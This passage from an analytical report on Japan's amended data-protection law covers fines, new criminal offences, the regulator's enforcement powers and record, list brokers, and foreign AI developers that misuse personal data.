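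South Korea's maximum fine took effect in September 2026. MLex (2026) reported that it applies to repeat violations, breaches affecting at least 10 million people, and breaches after a company has disobeyed a corrective order. The last two groups include the kind of mass leak that Japan left out. According to Financial News (2026), regulators exclude revenue unrelated to the violation, so the maximum is less severe than it sounds. South Korea also adds 20% to the fine for one repeat violation, 40% for two and 80% for three or more. If Japan added 80% to a fine equal to the gain, a violation would still be profitable on average if the chance of a fine was below 56%.

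A European fine of 8 billion yen would make the sale unprofitable even if the chance of a fine were only 0.4%. However, regulators rarely impose the maximum, and Uga acknowledged that fines in the EU and China are often far below it. He argued that a high maximum still deters companies because they have to plan for the worst case. He described the Japanese fine as mild by comparison, since it takes only what the company gained unlawfully. A Japanese company can estimate its worst case before it breaks the law, because it knows what the buyer is paying.

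Japan could strengthen its fine without basing it on turnover. If the law set the fine at five times the gain, the developer that sold 50,000 records would owe 150 million yen, and the sale would stop being worthwhile once the chance of a fine reached 20%. A hospital that carelessly shared records for 8 million yen would owe at most 40 million, however large its annual budget. This would address much of the fear that one mistake could cost a company far more than a project would earn. It would not help with poor security or with misuse that nobody pays for, because there would be no gain to multiply. For those violations, the Diet would have to set a fixed sum or use turnover.

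## Criminal penalties and the Commission's power to enforce

The administrative fine applies only to businesses, and only for large violations that involved payment. Criminal penalties can also apply to an individual employee who steals a customer list of any size. The Commission can also order a business to stop violating the law. All three measures depend on someone discovering the violation and having time to pursue it.

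### What the amendment makes criminal

Most breaches of the Act become crimes only if a business disobeys an order from the Commission. The main exception is supplying or stealing a database of personal information. The amendment widens that crime and adds another, obtaining personal information by improper means, which also needs no prior order.

| Conduct | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Improperly supplying or stealing data, in business (Article 178) or a public body (Article 179) | Up to 1 year in prison or a 500,000 yen fine | Up to 2 years or 1 million yen |
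| Intent required for that crime | To profit improperly | To profit improperly or to cause harm |
| Obtaining personal information by deception, violence, threats or breach of the holder's control (Article 180) | No separate crime | Up to 2 years or 1 million yen |
| Lying to a list broker that checks a buyer (Article 186) | No penalty | Non-criminal penalty of up to 100,000 yen |

The maximum sentences in the table come from Watanabe's July guide to the enacted law. In their April notes on the bill, Watanabe and colleagues instead gave three years or 5 million yen for supplying or stealing data, and one year or 1 million yen for the new crime. The Diet passed the bill unchanged, so the two sets can't both be right, and a company should check the official text before quoting a maximum to its staff. These figures are for individuals. Under the existing Act, a court can fine a company up to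 100 million yen for illegally supplying a database or disobeying an order.

The change to the intent requirement extends the crime to people who leak data out of spite. The old crime didn't apply to a dismissed clinic worker who posted the patient list online to ruin her former employer, because she earned nothing from it. The amended crime covers her because the intended victim can be the company as well as the patients. A hospital that makes an honest mistake under the statistics exception commits no crime, because it intends neither to profit nor to cause harm.

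The database crime also covers some cases that the administrative fine misses, such as an AI developer's sale of 900 HIV patients' records. Prosecutors could charge whoever arranged that sale. They could also charge a contractor's employee who sells a client's list. It is less clear whether a contractor "steals" data by secretly training its own model on it.

### The new crime and the fine for deceptive collection

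News reports sometimes merge the new crime with the administrative fine for collecting data by deception. They overlap, but they have different conditions.

| | Crime (Article 180) | Administrative fine (for breaching Article 20(1)) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Prosecutors and a court | The Commission |
| Method | Deception, violence, threats or breach of the holder's control | Deception or other improper means |
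| State of mind | An aim to profit improperly or cause harm | Failure to take reasonable care |
| Use of the information | Not necessary | Necessary |
| Scale and payment | No minimum | More than 1,000 people, and a payment |

A man who phones a clinic, pretends to be a patient's brother and obtains her new address to threaten her may commit the crime. He can't receive an administrative fine because he took only one person's details and nobody paid him. A company that runs a fake prize draw to collect 20,000 phone numbers for paid sales campaigns could face both criminal penalties and an administrative fine.

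Watanabe and colleagues suggest that "breach of the holder's control" may include getting around a login, misusing a work computer, exceeding one's access rights and exploiting a software flaw. A developer that scrapes open web pages probably doesn't breach anyone's control, but one that gets past the login of a private patients' forum might. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer wanted to cause harm or make an improper profit, and courts would have to decide whether ordinary income from an AI model can be improper.

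### What starts in January 2027

The penalty for lying to a list broker is the only change in the first table that is certain to take effect on 17 January 2027. Watanabe writes that "part" of the penalty provisions start that day, a considerable part according to the April notes, but neither source lists Articles 178 to 180 by number. The longer sentences and the new crime may therefore start in January or with the main part of the law. Companies lose nothing by preparing for the earlier date, since honest businesses need no extra time to comply with a ban on obtaining data by threats.

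Watanabe includes the ban on false answers among the January provisions, but not the broker's duty to ask the questions. For up to 18 months, people may therefore face penalties for lying in response to questions that brokers don't yet have to ask.

### Earlier orders, and orders to tell people

The Commission must make a recommendation before it can issue an order, except in an emergency. The amendment lowers the test for both ordinary and emergency orders under Article 148.

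| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Order after a business ignores a recommendation without good reason | Serious harm to people's rights is imminent | There is a risk of serious harm |
| Emergency order | Serious harm is already occurring | Serious harm is imminent |

If a list broker has agreed to send a fraud group the addresses of 40,000 elderly people on Friday, the new test would allow the Commission to issue an emergency order on Thursday. Uga welcomed the change but told BUSINESS LAWYERS that the law shouldn't require a recommendation before an order, because nobody can fully erase data once it has spread online. The Commission could still use informal guidance in mild cases. His argument is strong for leaks and sales, where a few days can determine how far the data spreads, but weaker for disputes over matters such as the wording of a public notice, where a recommendation gives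 the business a fair chance to fix the problem.

The Commission will also be able to order a business to notify the people affected, publish the facts of the violation or take other steps to protect them. Suppose the hospital in Sendai sent an AI developer names that the project plainly didn't need. The Commission could order the hospital to write to all 300,000 patients. The woman with epilepsy would then learn of the transfer and have grounds to demand that the developer stop using her record. This power partly makes up for the lack of individual notice, but only after the Commission has found a violation.

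Publicity can also work as a sanction. The Act provides for naming a business only when it disobeys an order. But the Commission often names businesses at the recommendation stage, and sometimes when it only gives guidance, according to Watanabe and Koshida's newsletter on its latest annual report, *個人情報保護委員会「令和７年度年次報告」のご報告* (2026). According to the annual report, the Commission does this when, for example, a widely used service is likely to harm people's rights or a business keeps breaking the law on purpose.

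The new tests apply only to violations committed after the main part of the law takes effect.

### Requests to cloud hosts and search services

An order achieves little if the violator ignores it or cannot be found. Article 148-2 therefore lets the Commission ask companies that support a violation, such as cloud hosts, platforms and search services, to help stop it.

A case from the year to March 2026 shows where this could be useful. A website collected news reports about people accused of sex crimes and published their details on a map. The Commission found that the site broke the bans on improper use and on sharing data without consent, even though the information had already been published. If the operator of such a site refused to take it down, the Commission could ask the hosting company to remove it and search services to stop listing it.

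These companies don't have to comply with the Commission's requests. Uga thinks the Diet could have let the Commission issue orders to them, since they indirectly support violations that may cause serious harm. Starting with requests is defensible because a host has usually broken no rule itself and can't easily judge whether its customer has. But the customer may bring a claim against a host that complies and cuts off the service, and Watanabe and colleagues note that the effect of a request on civil liability is unsettled. Large hosts will probably cooperate anyway. Orders would help most with the hosts that fraud groups choose, which are the least likely to cooperate, provided those hosts had staff or assets in Japan.

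### Firms that trade in lists of personal data

At the end of March 2026, 266 businesses were registered to pass on personal data under the opt-out system, 25 more than a year earlier. The amendment requires them to check a buyer's name, address, representative and intended use before they hand over data, and to record the intended use.

Two cases explain the checks. On 16 May 2025, the Commission issued an emergency order and a recommendation to the broker Business Planning. The firm had sold personal information knowing that the buyer might use it illegally, which exposed people to calls from a fraud group. It had also failed to keep required records of its sales. In September, the Commission issued a recommendation to another broker, Chuo Business Service, which knew that its data might reach fraudsters.

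A fraudster will lie about his plans, and a penalty of 100,000 yen won't deter someone who expects to steal millions. The checks are more useful against brokers, because a firm that must ask why a buyer wants a list of widows over 80, and record the answer, will find it harder to claim later that it suspected nothing. The police could also use the recorded name and address as a starting point, even if both are false. The checks do nothing about people who sell stolen lists without registering, who are more likely to be charged with the new crime or with supplying a database.

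### The Commission's record and resources

MLex reported in April that experts disagreed about whether the amendment would strengthen the Commission or constrain it through concessions to business. On paper, the Commission gains a good deal of power, but its record suggests that it may not use it often. The table, drawn from Watanabe and Koshida's summary of the annual report, shows the Commission's dealings with businesses in the last two fiscal years.

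| | Year to March 2025 | Year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leak reports handled | 19,056 | 17,139 |
| Guidance or advice | 395 | 455 |
| Inspections | 47 | 148 |
| Formal demands for a report | 148 | 19 |
| Recommendations | 1 | 2 |
| Orders | 0 | 1 |

Other counts of guidance are higher. MLex's *Japan privacy regulator highlights law review, fewer breach notifications* (2026) gives 506 measures across the private and public sectors, and Jiji Press's *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025* gives 649.

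The two recommendations and the order in the latest year all concerned the same two list brokers, so no other business in Japan received a formal measure. Guidance may be enough for a pharmacy that hands a customer the wrong prescription, but it is a weak response to a company that profits from misusing personal data. The Commission issued only one emergency order in some 20 years, partly because the old test was strict. The amendment loosens that test, so if orders are still this rare a few years after the change takes effect, the likely reasons will be too few staff or too much caution.

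Staff numbers seriously limit the Commission's ability to enforce the law. According to MLex's *Japan's data privacy watchdog to see slight headcount, budget jumps* (2025), the Commission planned to add five people and reach 242 by March 2027, with a budget of 3.57 billion yen for the year. It received 19,417 leak reports from businesses and public bodies in the year to March 2026, or about 80 per employee, counting those who write rules or answer the telephone. Since 2023 it has also overseen local governments. The amendment also requires it to calculate fines, monitor project notices and settle facial-data complaints, and the hacking wave of 2026 adds many large cases.

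The Commission has requested a 10.4% budget increase for the fiscal year starting in April 2027 to implement the amended Act, according to MLex's *Japan's PPC seeks 10% budget increase to implement amended data-protection law*. That would add roughly 370 million yen to this year's budget. The increase could pay for some investigators or better software, but it is small for a regulator that will have to trace hidden data sales for the first time. The Commission does not appear to have published a figure for extra staff with the request.

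The police and prosecutors are unlikely to fill the gap. Uga said they are too busy with offences under the Penal Code to pursue breaches of regulatory laws, and that criminal penalties for such breaches hardly function. He gave no number of cases. Doubling the maximum sentence adds little if courts rarely impose the penalty. The new crime may be enforced more often, because the police are familiar with deception and threats and often find lists of victims when they investigate telephone fraud. They could add the charge to a case they are already pursuing. They are unlikely to discover an AI developer's misuse of hospital records in this way.

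### Foreign AI companies with no assets in Japan

The Act covers foreign companies only when they offer goods or services to people in Japan, so a developer that scrapes Japanese forums for a model it doesn't offer there may fall outside it. Where the Act does apply, the Commission can give guidance, demand reports and issue orders, as it can with a Japanese company. In 2023 it warned two American companies in the OpenAI group, but the warning was guidance, so they would not have faced a fine for refusing to follow it.

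Collecting an administrative fine is much harder. If a foreign developer has no bank account, office or other property in Japan, the authorities have nothing to seize, and foreign courts generally don't collect another country's fines. Prosecutors face a similar problem with defendants who never enter Japan.

How much the Commission can still do depends on how the developer got the data. If a Japanese hospital supplied it under the statistics exception, the Commission can act against the hospital, which must ensure that the foreign recipient maintains an equivalent standard of protection. The Commission could order the hospital to stop further transfers and notify its patients, and could fine it if the conditions for a fine were met. These measures would not recover records already on a server abroad, so a careful hospital might let the developer train its model only on computers in Japan.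 If the developer scraped the data itself, the Commission has no Japanese provider to hold responsible and would have to rely on publicity, requests to hosts and search services, or help from a foreign regulator.

Publicity will probably work on a large AI company that wants Japanese banks and ministries as customers, but it won't work on a small scraping firm that sells datasets anonymously. Foreign regulators may help if the conduct also breaks their own law, and the Commission held 79 meetings with foreign authorities in the year to March 2026. *2026年度行政事業レビューシート* (2026), the Commission's review of its own spending programme, lists effective supervision of businesses in Japan and abroad as one of the Commission's tasks. The upper house committee's request that it monitor foreign companies' notices is a practical place to begin because inspectors can read a website from Tokyo, though they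 can't easily check whether the company does what it promises there.

### Two planned laws

The government is preparing to add penalties to Japan's separate AI law, which the Diet passed in May 2025 mainly to promote the use of AI. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026) reports that a government panel outlined a bill on 27 November 2026 that would require providers of advanced AI to take steps against cyberattacks and AI operators to report serious incidents. The government could issue recommendations and orders, and punish businesses that disobey an order. Uga considers this same indirect approach weak in privacy law. The incident reports could help the Commission if they covered models that reveal personal data and the government passed them on, but the outline centres on cyberattacks.

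The other plan would change Japan's economic security law. In October 2026 the Thai news agency InfoQuest, citing Kyodo, reported that organisations with large amounts of sensitive data would have to notify the state before passing it to others. The data would include medical histories, locations, fingerprints, facial recognition data, genetic information and financial transactions. The duty would probably cover several hundred organisations, including banks and hospitals, and would also apply to storing the data with outside cloud services. The government is also considering a system for deciding whether to allow a transfer. It aims to submit a bill in 2027, and experts were to discuss penalties for organisations that avoid the duty.

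The plan is meant to stop hostile foreign actors from using the data for surveillance or blackmail. It could also give the state advance notice of large transfers under the statistics exception, notice that the privacy amendment does not require. The government refused to make AI developers seek certification, yet it is now considering advance checks on some of the same transfers for national security. If hospitals have to file these notices anyway, they could send the Commission a copy with very little extra effort, and its inspectors would know which transfers to check before anything went wrong.
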